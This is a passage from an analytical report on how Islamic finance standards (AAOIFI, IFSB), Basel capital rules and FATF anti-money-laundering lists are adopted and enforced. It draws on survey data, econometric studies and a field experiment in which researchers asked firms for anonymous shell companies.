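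- a partner, investment manager or agent may not promise to buy the assets back at face value, though it may promise to buy them at market value or at a price agreed at the time;
- a tenant in a lease-based sukuk may promise to buy the assets at face value, provided it is not also a partner, manager or agent;
- Sharia boards must check the actual contracts and how the parties carry them out, as well as the general structure.

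The scholars also urged banks to do less debt business and more genuine profit and loss sharing. They let existing sukuk stand. Some regulators later endorsed this advice. The State Bank of Pakistan adopted the resolution along with AAOIFI's sukuk standard, and the Central Bank of Bahrain's rulebook repeats the ban on buybacks at face value.

### The ruling or the financial crisis

Sukuk issuance fell by more than half in 2008, but the type of contract made a large difference. Maurer gives these figures from the rating agency Moody's:

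| Contract | Change in issuance, 2007 to 2008 | Position under the resolution |
|---|---|---|
| *Musharaka*, a partnership with capital from both sides | −83% | No buyback at face value by the partner |
| *Mudaraba*, a partnership with capital from investors only | −68% | No buyback at face value by the manager |
| *Murabaha*, a resale at a mark-up on credit | almost −60% | Represents a debt, so generally not tradable |
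| *Ijara*, a lease | −8% | Buyback at face value allowed for the tenant |

The global credit crisis better explains the overall fall in issuance. Issuance fell by 59% in Malaysia, which had no duty to follow AAOIFI, and by 55% in the Gulf, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Sukuk Issuance Down by Over 50 Pct in 2008*. If the ruling had caused much of the decline, issuance should have fallen more in the Gulf than in Malaysia. The comparison is rough, since Malaysian issuers may also have wanted to sell to Gulf investors.

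Sukuk's share of the Gulf bond market also suggests that the ruling did little to reduce issuance. *Shari'ah compliance issues hit sukuk* (Bundhun, 2009) reported that this share rose from 40% in 2007 to 45% in 2008. Borrowers put off by the ruling could have issued conventional bonds instead, as some UAE borrowers may have done in 2021, and sukuk's share would then have fallen. According to IFR, Moody's estimated that 2008 issuance would have been almost three times the actual $15 billion without the crisis. That would have been nearly $45 billion, close to the $47 billion that Moody's counted for 2007, so by this estimate the ruling explains little of the fall.

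The ruling may have had more effect early in 2008. MEED reported that Gulf sukuk issuance dropped from $21 billion in the first eight months of 2007 to $11 billion in the same months of 2008, while conventional issuance stayed flat. Sukuk borrowers paid 2.01 percentage points above the interbank lending rate at the end of January, and 3.19 points above it by September. MEED attributed an early part of this rise to AAOIFI's criticism and a later part, in April, to the wider market. Bankers disagreed about the cause at the time. A Standard Chartered executive said that borrowing costs had risen across the region, with little sign that Islamic products were worse affected.

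The crisis is a weaker explanation for the shift between contracts. A shortage of credit should have hurt lease-based sukuk too, but Moody's reported that they fell by only 8%. According to Emirates 24|7's *Sukuk outlook is still good*, leases made up more than 45% of the 2008 market, and Standard & Poor's thought this was "most probably" a direct result of the Sharia debate. Given the 8% fall, leases would have had only about a fifth of the market in 2007. Some of the shift may also reflect which borrowers could still get credit. Coats and Motani note that companies often used large partnership sukuk to pay for takeovers and major building projects, and such plans were vulnerable in a credit crisis. Even so, the ruling probably had a substantial effect on the choice of contract and only a small effect on total issuance.

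### What changed with the move to leases

The resolution allowed a tenant to promise a buyback at face value, so an issuer could replace a partnership with a lease and keep the payments almost unchanged, with rent replacing the profit payment. AAOIFI's scholars drew this legal distinction between leases and partnerships because a landlord and tenant can agree on a rent in advance, but nobody can know in advance what a joint business will earn. A guaranteed profit therefore contradicts the idea of a partnership.

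Indonesia's first international sukuk, in April 2009, showed that the new form did not have to make much difference to investors. A shell company owned by the finance ministry bought 66 parcels of state property and leased them back to the government. Investors ordered about $3 billion of an issue originally planned at $500 million. Standard & Poor's gave it the same rating as the government's other commercial debt, because Indonesia stated that the payments would rank equally with that debt. Investors relied on Indonesia's finances rather than the value of the property.

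Some partnership sukuk did change in substance. *Balancing Shariah Authenticity and Market Stability* (2025) reports that some issuers replaced the fixed repayment with an amount that could vary with the value of the assets. But it concludes that most of the market adapted by using leases, many of which still guaranteed investors their capital.

Issuers who made this change complied with the resolution, which expressly permitted it. But compliance did not bring them much closer to the profit and loss sharing the resolution was meant to encourage, so the decoupling here was between practice and result.

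AAOIFI also made a concession to the market in 2008. Under its accounting rules, a fall in the market value of sukuk reduced holders' reported income, while holders of conventional bonds could treat such a fall as temporary and leave it out of income. Market participants complained that this was unfair during a crisis. In October, AAOIFI amended the rule after an urgent meeting, without its usual draft and public hearing.

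### Draft Standard 62

In November 2023 AAOIFI published a draft standard that would close much of the gap between the legal form of a sukuk and its economic effect. The seller would have to transfer actual ownership of the assets, and investors would share in both the gains and the liabilities. A right to rental income alone would not be enough, according to *United Arab Emirates*, an analysis by the law firm Baker McKenzie. An issuer could not use an asset if the law did not permit the transfer of its ownership. According to *Balancing Shariah Authenticity and Market Stability*, the draft was also meant to end capital guarantees, including buybacks at a fixed price.

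AAOIFI's religious argument for the change is that a person may earn a profit only by bearing the matching risk, and that an owner who can neither gain nor lose from an asset does not really own it. "Sukuk can never be a conventional bond," AAOIFI's secretary general, Omar Mustafa Ansari, told Bloomberg, according to EnterpriseAM's *AAOIFI delays Standard 62 rollout amid growing concerns over its appeal*. S&P Global Ratings (2025) reports that AAOIFI also wanted to harmonise sukuk requirements, especially in countries that had adopted its standards. A practical argument was that investors who truly own the assets should be able to take or sell them quickly if the issuer defaults.

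Past defaults give this practical argument some support. *Sukuk defaults* (Zaheer and van Wijnbergen, 2025) covers three cases, including these two. East Cameron Partners, an American oil and gas company, sold investors a royalty right in its production through a sukuk of about $166 million. When it filed for bankruptcy in October 2008, it asked the court to treat the sale as a loan, which would have let other creditors share the assets. The court refused, and after further negotiation the assets went to the sukuk investors. Saad Group, a Saudi conglomerate, defaulted on a $650 million sukuk in 2009. The land behind it was still in the chairman's name, and investors had a claim only on the payments. By November 2015 their certificates were worth less than four cents on the dollar.

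Three cases are not enough to show how much ownership contributed. East Cameron's investors also had access to an American bankruptcy court, while Saad's had to pursue frozen assets through Saudi proceedings. Bashar Al Natoor, head of Islamic finance at Fitch, made a similar point to Naoufal (2026): legal ownership does not by itself ensure better recoveries, and few of the main sukuk countries have tested it in practice.

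### Objections and delay

Issuers' first objection was to giving up their assets. A government may be unwilling to transfer an airport or port to foreign investors, or its constitution may forbid it. Companies would have to remove the assets from their balance sheets and pay for the transfer and registration. Standard Chartered's head of Islamic banking, Khurram Hilal, told Naoufal that true sales were legally possible but the market preferred asset-based sukuk because they were easier to execute and closer to what issuers and investors wanted.

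Investors would have to judge buildings and businesses instead of the borrower's credit, and many funds hold sukuk in portfolios reserved for fixed-income products. Banks can often record a bond at a steady value until it matures, but a genuinely asset-backed sukuk would probably not qualify for this treatment under international accounting standards. The bank would then have to record every change in market value, which would make its reported profits less stable.

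Fitch Ratings warned that it could not rate a sukuk under its existing sukuk criteria if the final repayment depended on market prices. It also expected legal uncertainty, because most major Islamic finance countries lack established markets for selling pools of assets to investors. The sukuk market could split if only some countries adopted the standard. Fitch said the disruption might be minimal if most sukuk kept their present economic form, as they had after Standard 59 led to the new tangibility clauses.

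These objections are commercially serious, but several are complaints that sukuk would no longer behave like bonds, which is what AAOIFI intended. The objections about law and enforcement are harder for AAOIFI to answer, because a transfer of title gives investors little protection if a court will not recognise it, and AAOIFI cannot change national property law.

The stakes were also higher than in 2008, when AAOIFI only gave advice. The UAE's 2018 mandate also covers AAOIFI's future standards, so a final Standard 62 could become compulsory in one of the largest markets. The mandate had made AAOIFI's earlier rules effective, but it may have made this one harder to pass because it gave issuers and banks more reason to fight over the wording before AAOIFI approved it.

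AAOIFI extended the deadline for comments twice, to the end of July 2024. In early 2025 it still expected to approve the standard that year and give issuers one to three years to adapt, according to S&P Global Ratings. In April AAOIFI said in a press release that its scholars were amending the first draft in response to the industry's comments. In November 2025 Ansari told Bloomberg, "We have put it on hold." He promised at least one more round of consultation with central banks, large issuers, rating agencies and lawyers, and said the core aim had not changed. IFN Investor reported that AAOIFI still expected to exempt existing sukuk and allow a transition period.

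EnterpriseAM described a possible compromise in which a sukuk would pay like debt in normal times and give investors an owner's rights after a default. This would address AAOIFI's concern about recoveries, but investors would still bear little of the ordinary risk of owning the asset. Naoufal also expects a compromise, with clearer documents and stronger Sharia governance rather than a full move to asset-backed sukuk. Malaysia is pursuing its own approach. In June 2026 the Securities Commission Malaysia issued guidance asking Sharia advisers to consider the wider value a sukuk creates as well as whether it complies.

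### Measuring compliance

AAOIFI keeps no official record of which sukuk comply with its existing standards, according to comments in EnterpriseAM by Mehdi Popotte, a sukuk portfolio manager at Arqaam Capital. The share that comply is therefore hard to check, and buyers depend on the Sharia board that approved each deal. Scholars who write AAOIFI's standards often sit on such boards, so the same person may help to write a rule and then advise a bank on how to satisfy it.

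Researchers have tried to measure compliance inside banks, but their results depend heavily on their sources. *Adoption of AAOIFI accounting standards by Islamic banks of Bahrain* (Sarea and Hanefah, 2013) found "full convergence" with AAOIFI's accounting standards. Its sample consisted only of accountants working in the banks, who had an obvious reason to answer favourably because Bahrain's mandate made compliance a legal duty for their own departments. The finding may still be correct, because a mandate with supervision should produce high compliance. But it covers only accounting and does not establish that the banks' contracts met AAOIFI's Sharia standards.

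Scoring published accounts depends less on the banks' opinion of themselves. A researcher lists the items that a standard requires and checks whether each one appears. If 40 items apply to a bank and it reports 30, it scores 75%. Another researcher can repeat the exercise. However, a high score shows only that the bank disclosed what it should. In a *murabaha*, for instance, the bank must own the goods before it resells them, but its accounts may record the sale correctly without showing whether it owned them first. Interviews with the staff who handle these sales can uncover such problems, although the findings depend on how candid the staff are and which banks agree to take part.

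Contracts and accounts can also contradict each other. Zaheer and van Wijnbergen compared the documents of Investment Dar, a Kuwaiti company that defaulted on a partnership sukuk in 2009. The partnership agreement for its 2006 sukuk said that both sides would share profits and losses, but the prospectus promised investors a return at a fixed margin above a market interest rate. The company kept the partnership's vehicles and property registered in its own name, and its annual accounts listed its sukuk as debt.

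## The Islamic Financial Services Board and the IMF

The Islamic Financial Services Board (IFSB) writes standards for the authorities that supervise Islamic finance. It began work in Kuala Lumpur in 2003, and its members include central banks, other financial supervisors and multilateral bodies. AAOIFI's Sharia standards set out what makes a contract acceptable, while the IFSB's banking standards deal mainly with a bank's safety: how much capital it holds, how it manages risk and what it discloses.

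Many of these standards adapt the Basel Committee's rules to Islamic banks. *Comparative Study on the Implementation of Selected IFSB Standards* (Casey, 2015) examines four of them. Three correspond to the parts of the Basel capital framework on capital requirements, supervisors' reviews of banks and public disclosure. The fourth covers Sharia governance, including the role of a bank's religious board, and has no Basel equivalent.

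A bank has no duty to follow an IFSB standard until its supervisor writes the standard into national rules. In Bahrain, the central bank alerts banks when the IFSB publishes a draft and warns them that it may not consult them again. Once the IFSB finalizes the standard, the central bank drafts its own rules and asks the industry to comment. Each bank then submits a list of the gaps between its current practice and the new rules, and supervisors follow up on it.

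Supervisors also have to make choices that the IFSB leaves open. For example, its capital standard includes a factor, α, for the share of the risk on assets funded by profit-sharing accounts that the bank's own capital must cover. In simplified form, the bank's capital ratio is:

capital ÷ (risk-weighted assets − (1 − α) × risk-weighted assets funded by profit-sharing accounts)

An α of 0.5 has the same effect as Bahrain's 2001 rule. Under either, a bank with capital of 6, risk-weighted assets of 100 and profit-sharing accounts of 60 would have a capital ratio of 6/70, or 8.6%. If α is 0.8, the same bank subtracts only 12 from its risk-weighted assets, and its ratio is 6/88, or 6.8%. The bank would therefore meet the 8% minimum in a country that sets α at 0.5 and miss it in one that sets α at 0.8, although both supervisors could truthfully report that they had implemented the standard.

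### What supervisors report

The IFSB has surveyed its member supervisors since 2011. The 2013 results below come from *IFSB Standards Implementation* (Ahmed and Khokher, 2014), the 2015 results from IFSB (2016), and the 2021 results from the IFSB's *Islamic Financial Services Industry Stability Report 2022* (2022).

| Survey | Authorities that answered | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 33 | 13 had implemented at least one standard |
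| 2015 | 39, from 27 countries | 18 had implemented at least one standard; nine had implemented more than half of the 11 banking standards |
| 2021 | 38, of which 30 answered on banking | They had completely implemented 51% of the key standards, and 47% of those on banking |

The 2015 and 2021 figures measure different things. The 18 in 2015 is the number of authorities that had implemented at least one standard, while the 51% in 2021 is a share of standards.

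Results for particular subjects are easier to compare over time. In 2013, six of 25 banking supervisors said they had fully implemented the IFSB's capital standard. In 2021, 18 of 30 said they had implemented its standards on capital. The number for risk management rose from six to 17. Different authorities answered in the two years, but formal adoption probably grew considerably.

Comparisons over shorter periods show less progress. Ahmed and Khokher, both senior IFSB officials, reported improvement "in all dimensions" of banking implementation between 2011 and 2013. But among the 14 authorities they compared, the share that had completed a standard rose for only two of the six standards and stayed the same for the other four. The 15 banking supervisors that answered in both 2020 and 2021 reported that they had completed 56% of the banking standards in both years.

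Supervisors grade themselves in these surveys, and the IFSB does not verify their answers. In 2021 a few authorities said they were still planning or working on standards they had marked as complete a year earlier. Casey also cites a 2000 IMF study in which countries rated their own compliance with the Basel Committee's core principles for bank supervision substantially higher than IMF and World Bank assessors did. The countries had often misunderstood the purpose of a principle.

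The surveys also cover only the authorities that replied, and the IFSB described the 2021 response rate as very low. Only 18 of that year's 38 respondents had taken part the year before. Authorities that have implemented little may have less reason to reply, in which case the 51% figure is too high for the membership as a whole.

More recent figures are harder to find. The IFSB's web page on the survey explains its purpose but gives no results, and neither the 2025 nor the 2026 IFSB stability report lists a survey chapter in its contents. The foreword to the IFSB's *Islamic Financial Services Industry Stability Report 2025* (2025) credits wider adoption of the standards with making the industry more stable. It does not compare countries that adopted the standards with similar countries that did not, so the claim remains untested.

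Even a supervisor that implements every standard may miss some risks. In its *Islamic Financial Stability Report 2026* (2026), the IFSB warns about "hybrid" products, which use Islamic contracts to reproduce the risks of conventional credit. One common form works much like the *bay' al-'inah* that Malaysia permits, except that the customer sells the asset to a third party for cash instead of back to the bank. Hybrid products dominate both lending and funding in some countries, and the IFSB says that existing rules for banks do not fully capture their risks. A bank could therefore follow the rules faithfully and still be less safe than intended, which is a gap between practice and result.

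### The IMF's endorsement

In May 2018 the IMF's Executive Board agreed to use the IFSB's core principles for banking in its assessments of some countries. The decision applied to assessments of bank supervision begun after 1 January 2019 (IMF 2018). The IMF would now examine how supervisors in those countries oversaw Islamic banks.

In such an assessment, IMF staff compare a country's banking rules and supervision with a list of principles and report where they fall short. According to an IMF staff paper, the IFSB's list largely follows the Basel Committee's, with five additional principles specific to Islamic banking. Assessors use the IFSB's list in countries where all banks are Islamic. In countries with both Islamic and conventional banks, they use the Basel list plus the five additional principles if Islamic banks have at least 15% of the market. Below that threshold, the IMF can support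 adoption through technical assistance.

In 2021, the IFSB counted 15 jurisdictions where Islamic banking was systemically important, meaning large enough for its troubles to threaten the wider financial system. The decision therefore directly affected only a minority of the more than 60 countries that the IMF said had Islamic banking.

An assessment can lead to changes in the law. Casey noted that many of the banking recommendations in Malaysia's 2013 assessment concerned the supervisor's powers or practices, and thought new financial laws had probably dealt with many of the issues about powers. But the assessments cover only broad principles, and a country can satisfy a principle on capital without adopting the IFSB's detailed formula. They also concentrate on the countries that matter most internationally. When Casey wrote, no assessment was available for Jordan or Sudan, though both had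 strong records of implementing IFSB standards.

There is little sign that adoption rose soon after the IMF's decision. In early 2021, two years after the new policy took effect, 12 of 30 banking supervisors said they had implemented the IFSB's core principles, while 21 had implemented its standard on Sharia governance, which the IMF had not endorsed. The completion rate among repeat respondents was also flat between 2020 and 2021. Neither figure rules out a later effect. Two years is a short time to assess countries and change their laws, and the COVID-19 pandemic covered much of that period. A better test would compare countries just above the 15% threshold with countries just below it, before and after 2019.

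### Staff shortages or unwillingness

Supervisors often blame slow adoption on a shortage of expertise. In both 2011 and 2013, they ranked the lack of trained staff second, after the need to change their regulatory framework. In 2014, the IFSB asked separately about changes that require new laws, which often need a legislature's approval. Supervisors ranked these changes as the most serious obstacle and the lack of trained staff third. In 2021, 59% of respondents cited their staff's lack of knowledge of Islamic finance, 56% gaps between national rules and IFSB standards, and 54% the time required.

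These answers probably understate unwillingness. In 2014, supervisors rated challenges including law, staff, cost and data, but not opposition from banks or lack of interest among their own managers. An official may also find it easier to admit a staff shortage than to say that Islamic finance is a low priority.

Casey also reports more detailed questions from the 2014 survey, which about ten authorities answered for each standard. They rated possible difficulties from 1 to 5, with higher scores for those that applied more. For all four standards, the highest-rated difficulty was that implementation required knowledge of Islamic finance that few of the relevant staff had. Even for the capital standard, this scored only 2.64, so the average supervisor did not strongly agree. Supervisors were less worried about enforcing the rules afterwards, and Casey suggests that turning a standard into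 national rules may take more skill than supervising banks under them. Of the four, the capital standard also scored highest for being too detailed and second highest for being too unspecific. In interviews, one authority complained that the IFSB had left out subjects the Basel rules covered, such as banks' internal risk models, and that the authority had to fill the gaps itself.

Casey then compared four countries with strong records (Bahrain, Jordan, Malaysia and Sudan) with three that had made less progress (Bangladesh, Indonesia and Pakistan). All seven followed broadly similar steps to turn a standard into rules. The main difference was that the stronger group assumed from the start that they would implement international standards, and consulted banks about how to do so. In Indonesia, a G20 member, banks had to be convinced that a standard should be adopted at all, and this was often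 true of conventional standards too. Pakistan sometimes postponed standards because it judged them too burdensome for its small Islamic banks.

The disclosure standard's requirements differed from the international accounting rules that banks in Pakistan, Jordan and Malaysia used. Pakistan was reluctant to implement the standard for this reason, but Jordan and Malaysia both reported full implementation. Malaysia's supervisor pointed out that the accounting rules generally allow extra disclosures, and it required banks to make them.

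Some authorities did lack expertise. When Indonesia moved banking supervision from its central bank to a new agency, some experienced staff stayed there, and the new agency lost much of the knowledge of IFSB standards. Another authority had high turnover in its Islamic banking team, but said its main obstacle was getting approval from top management.

Casey concludes that commitment to implementing standards matters most. The evidence is suggestive, since it comes from only seven countries and almost entirely from the supervisors themselves. The three weaker performers were also candidates for technical assistance from the Asian Development Bank, which funded the study, so they had some reason to emphasise their need for help. Commitment may also depend partly on expertise, because a supervisor that helped draft a standard understands it better and can plan for it. Malaysia, for instance,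 included forthcoming IFSB standards in its three-year business plan.

The size of the Islamic sector also seems to matter. Ahmed and Khokher found that in countries where Islamic finance had at least a quarter of the market, authorities had completed 49% of the standards, compared with 21% across all countries with any Islamic market share. A larger sector gives a supervisor more reason both to adopt the standards and to hire specialists, so either willingness or expertise could explain this pattern. Lack of expertise slows adoption, especially of the complicated capital rules, but the evidence does not show that it matters more than unwillingness.

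The IFSB's main response has been training. It held 22 workshops in 2024 for more than 2,362 participants, up from 16 workshops and 622 participants in 2020, according to its *2024 Annual Report*. Supervisors can also ask for help with a specific problem. In 2024 the IFSB advised Tanzania's central bank on its capital standard and Kazakhstan's regulator on rules for conventional banks that offer Islamic services. It also joined the IMF on a mission to Somalia's central bank, the first time the two had provided technical assistance together. The IFSB's *Implementation Guidelines Report 2023* includes case studies from Indonesia, Nigeria, Pakistan and Sudan, written with help from those countries' supervisors.

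Individual assistance remains rare, with 20 cases in the five years to 2024. In 2014 Ahmed and Khokher said that demand for workshops far exceeded supply, and that the same IFSB staff wrote the standards, did research and taught the workshops. Attendance figures do not show whether a supervisor later changed its rules. If expertise were the main obstacle, authorities that received help should have adopted more standards afterwards than similar authorities that received none. The IFSB could check this against its own records.

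### The Basel Committee's published assessments

The Basel Committee has checked its members' rules since 2012 and publishes the results. One part of its programme tracks whether each member has adopted the standards on time. In the other, assessors compare a member's regulations in detail with the Basel minimum and judge whether any differences are serious. The assessors examine national rules, so a good result does not show that every bank follows them.

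The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 set up in 2009 to coordinate financial reform, summarised the findings in the FSB's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025). Members had adopted much of the 2010 package, which followed the financial crisis, and their rules generally complied well with it. Many had finished far behind schedule, however. The Basel Committee agreed a further set of revisions in 2017, due to take effect in January 2023, and several large members were still late in September 2025:

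- The United States had not implemented the revisions. It proposed rules in 2023, but these failed to win public acceptance, and it had not announced a new timetable.
- The United Kingdom had not implemented them either, but planned to start in 2027.
- The European Union had final rules on the risk of trading losses, but had delayed them.
- India had only draft rules on trading losses, and had taken no steps on the revised standard method for measuring credit risk.

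The FSB expected this round of reforms, known as Basel III, to take nearly 20 years from its start to full implementation. It left the reasons for the delays to a later report. A shortage of experts is unlikely to explain them in Washington, London or Brussels, though the FSB found in 2013 that many authorities in emerging economies considered staffing their most important constraint. Delay by some members can also lead others to delay. The Basel Committee warned in 2020 that late members put unnecessary pressure on those that had kept to the timetable, whose banks may have to compete with rivals under looser rules.

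Published assessments have made these delays visible but have not prevented them. Members might have been even slower without this scrutiny, but there is no comparable group of unassessed members to compare them with.

The IFSB has designed a similar programme for its own standards, and by 2022 it had approved a handbook and assessment templates. Supervisors can either have an outside team take part in the assessment, which would help correct for optimistic survey answers, or assess themselves without the IFSB's involvement. In repeated surveys about the kinds of support supervisors wanted, the share who considered the programme significant rose from 68% to 80% in 2021. Workshops were more popular, at 95%.

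## The Financial Action Task Force and its public lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) writes international rules against money laundering, the disguising of criminal profits as legitimate income. It cannot compel any state to follow them, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to do so, and many have passed new laws as a result. Like the Basel Committee, FATF publishes assessments of how well countries apply its standards. It also puts countries with serious weaknesses on a public list, which banks around the world consult.

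The G7 governments set up FATF in 1989 to fight the profits of the drug trade. Its 40 Recommendations now also cover the financing of terrorism and of weapons of mass destruction. They include making terrorist financing a crime and requiring banks to identify their customers, keep records and report suspicious transactions. FATF (2022) counted 37 governments and two regional organisations as members. Nine regional bodies apply the same rules to most other countries.

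### How a country gets on and off the grey list

FATF assesses countries through peer reviews called mutual evaluations. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), an Inter-American Development Bank working paper, describes the procedure. A team of about five experts, including specialists in law, finance and law enforcement, studies the country's documents and visits for around ten working days. The team then spends at least 27 weeks drafting its report and discussing it with the country. FATF's members decide on the final text at a plenary meeting.

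Each country receives 40 ratings for its laws, one for each Recommendation. It also receives 11 ratings for effectiveness, which cover goals such as understanding the country's risks and supervising its banks.

| Rating for a law | Meaning | Rating for effectiveness | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | No shortcomings | High | Minor improvements needed |
| Largely compliant | Minor shortcomings | Substantial | Moderate improvements needed |
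| Partially compliant | Moderate shortcomings | Moderate | Major improvements needed |
| Non-compliant | Major shortcomings | Low | Fundamental improvements needed |

Poor results can lead to a closer review. In the round of evaluations that began in 2013, any one of these results was enough to refer a country:

- one of the bottom two ratings on at least 20 of the 40 Recommendations;
- one of the bottom two ratings on at least three of six essential Recommendations, such as those on checking customers and reporting suspicious transactions;
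- a moderate or low rating on at least nine of the 11 effectiveness goals, with at least two rated low;
- a low rating on at least six of the 11 effectiveness goals.

A country could therefore have every required law in place and still face a review because the laws were not working. FATF could also review a country that delayed publication of its evaluation, or one that a member nominated because of a specific risk.

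A country under review gets time to fix its main problems. If it makes too little progress but commits to an action plan with deadlines, FATF puts it on the grey list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring". FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), published in June, lists 22. A separate blacklist for high-risk countries consisted of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar in October 2026, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, and to require extra checks on business with Myanmar.

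To leave the grey list, a country must complete all or nearly all of its action plan. Monaco had been on the list since June 2024 (NEWS.MC, *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?*, 2026). Its reforms received preliminary approval in June 2026, but it still had to pass an on-site assessment (Tanti, *Monaco clears major hurdle in bid to exit FATF grey list*, 2026). FATF removed Monaco at the end of October, after 28 months, along with Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. By 2022 FATF had publicly identified more than 80 jurisdictions, and over 60 of them had made the necessary changes and left the process.

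### Why banks react to the list

FATF does not ask banks to apply extra checks to customers from grey-listed countries, but national regulators encourage banks and other firms to take the list into account. The Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement* (2026) encourages firms to include grey-listing in their risk assessments. The US Treasury's financial crimes office told American banks to consider FATF's position on listed countries when they review their procedures.

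Banks also have commercial reasons to be careful. Extra checks cost money, and a bank that handles criminal funds risks a penalty from its regulator. Lagarda and Verastegui explain that many banks build official country lists into automated compliance systems, which they update when FATF publishes a decision. After a new listing, banks may then monitor payments more closely or lower their lending limits. A large international bank may also stop making foreign payments on behalf of local banks, a service called correspondent banking. A small bank with few customers in a listed country may find it cheaper to cut them off than to check them.

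The political scientist Julia Morse calls this mechanism market enforcement. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), she found that FATF's lists led international banks to move money away from listed states. Her data covered 39 countries, ten of them grey-listed, from 2010 to 2015, and she estimated that listing reduced bank inflows by about 15–16%.

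### What listing costs a country

*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF study by Kida and Paetzold (2021), looked at all types of foreign capital, including company investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and loans. It used quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 for 89 mostly emerging and developing countries. Missing data reduced the main sample to 81 countries, 28 of which FATF had grey-listed.

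A simple comparison of inflows before and after listing could be misleading, because a global downturn might arrive at the same time. Kida and Paetzold therefore estimated an equation of this form:

capital inflow = α × grey-listing + control variables + the country's usual inflow + unexplained remainder

Inflow is a percentage of the country's GDP for the quarter. The grey-listing variable equals 1 in a window around FATF's announcement and 0 otherwise. In the main version, the window extends three quarters in each direction. α is the average effect of listing during that window.

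Choosing the controls was difficult because there were 2,842 candidates, including variables such as American interest rates, commodity prices and credit ratings, and many combinations of them. Kida and Paetzold used lasso, a machine-learning method that discards variables that add little to a prediction. They ran it once to find the variables that predicted capital inflows and again to find those that predicted grey-listing, then controlled for every variable either run selected.

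The estimate of α was −7.6 (95% confidence interval −10.5 to −4.6), meaning that inflows fell by 7.6% of quarterly GDP. For a country with an annual GDP of $100 billion, or about $25 billion a quarter, that would be a loss of about $1.9 billion a quarter. Company investment, portfolio investment and other inflows such as loans each fell by roughly 3% to 3.6% of quarterly GDP.

The size of this effect is uncertain. The estimate falls to 4.8% with a window of one quarter in each direction and rises to 8.2% with a window of four. Only about 0.7% of the observations involved grey-listing, so the result depends on few episodes. Controls also cannot account for events that the data do not record, such as a banking scandal that might frighten investors and attract FATF's attention at the same time.

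Other studies have found smaller effects or none. Kida and Paetzold cite a 2009 study by Kudrle that found little systematic effect on bank flows in 38 tax havens. They also cite Collin, Cook and Soramaki, who found in records from SWIFT, the interbank messaging network, that the rest of the world sent 7–10% fewer payments to a country after it was added to the list.

Lagarda and Verastegui used data on 86 countries, 45 of them grey-listed, and estimated that inflows fell by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP, or $325 million to $650 million a quarter for the country in the example. They also looked for a sudden change at the date of publication and found a drop of 1.2–1.4 percentage points. They acknowledge that estimates depend on which countries researchers include and how they define listing. Banks can also buy detailed risk profiles of individual customers, which may make a country list less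 important to them. Listing probably reduces inflows, but 7.6% looks too high as a typical figure.

The list may be just as persuasive even if its financial effect is smaller, because a finance minister who expects investors to leave has a reason to change the law before anyone knows how many would leave.

### Laws on paper and laws in use

Morse found that listing significantly increased the number of states that criminalize terrorist financing. This is strong evidence that listing affects legislation, although listed countries tend to have weak laws and so have more room to improve. Laws have also improved in many unlisted countries. FATF reported in 2022 that satisfactory compliance with its Recommendations had risen to 76%, from 36% in 2012, and credited its evaluations and follow-up for the increase.

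The same report compared laws with effectiveness across 120 countries and territories. The figures below are the average share of ratings in the top two grades.

| Group | Laws | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| FATF members | 85% | 43% |
| Members of regional bodies only | 73% | 14% |
| All 120 | 76% | 21% |

Results were worse in some areas. Although 52% of the countries had adequate laws on identifying the real owners of companies, only 9% applied them effectively. Only 10% supervised banks and other firms effectively, and 97% were rated low or moderate for the firms' own preventive work. FATF complained that many countries took a "tick box" approach to adopting laws instead of focusing on results.

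Part of the gap arises because FATF updates a country's ratings for laws when the country improves those laws after an evaluation, while the effectiveness scores in the report all date from the original evaluations. On the Recommendation about assessing risk, these updates raised the share of countries with good ratings from 51% to 75%. Even if updates had raised the ratings on every other Recommendation by as much, the average for laws before the updates would have been about 52%, still far above the 21% for effectiveness.

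Countries also prepare specially for evaluations. In a sample of 59, nearly two-thirds completed their national risk assessment in the year before the evaluators' visit, which left many of them too little time to act on what they had learned. They had the document ready for the inspection, but often changed their practices later or not at all. This is the first kind of decoupling that Bromley and Powell described, between policy and practice.

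FATF's effectiveness ratings also don't show how much crime has fallen. Few countries prosecute complex laundering cases often, and FATF reported that authorities recover only "a tiny fraction" of criminal proceeds.

### Asking for an anonymous company

A more direct way to test a rule is to try to break it. Shell companies do no business of their own, and criminals use them to hold money under another name. FATF's rules are supposed to make it possible to find a company's real owner, so firms that set up companies for customers should ask for proof of identity.

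In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers and asked such firms for anonymous companies. They used 21 fictitious identities, according to Global Anticorruption Blog's *Global Shell Games* (2014). Some seemed harmless, while others resembled money launderers, corrupt officials or terrorist financiers. They sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries.

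In 48% of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% it asked for no identity documents at all. The firms believed they were dealing with real customers, so these figures describe ordinary behaviour better than a survey would. They may somewhat overstate how easy it was to obtain an anonymous company, since a firm that asked for nothing in its first emails could still have asked for identification before completing the sale.

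The researchers varied the emails at random to see what influenced the firms. AJPS's *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (2014) summarises one set of results, from more than 3,500 emails:

- An offer to pay extra made firms less likely to follow the rules.
- Signs of a link to terrorism reduced offers of an anonymous company, but also reduced the number of firms that followed the rules.
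- A mention of the American tax authority had the same two effects.

Both kinds of response could decline together because a firm could ignore the email. A firm that ignored it avoided a dangerous customer but did not carry out the identity check that the rules require.

*Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) analysed 1,639 firms in 176 countries. Firms in tax havens were the most compliant, while those in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, were significantly less compliant than firms in either tax havens or developing countries. The emails in this part of the experiment referred to international law, penalties or appropriate behaviour, while a comparison group received none of these messages. References to international law affected firms in tax havens. One possible reason is that tax havens depend on foreign business and had faced years of international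 pressure, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

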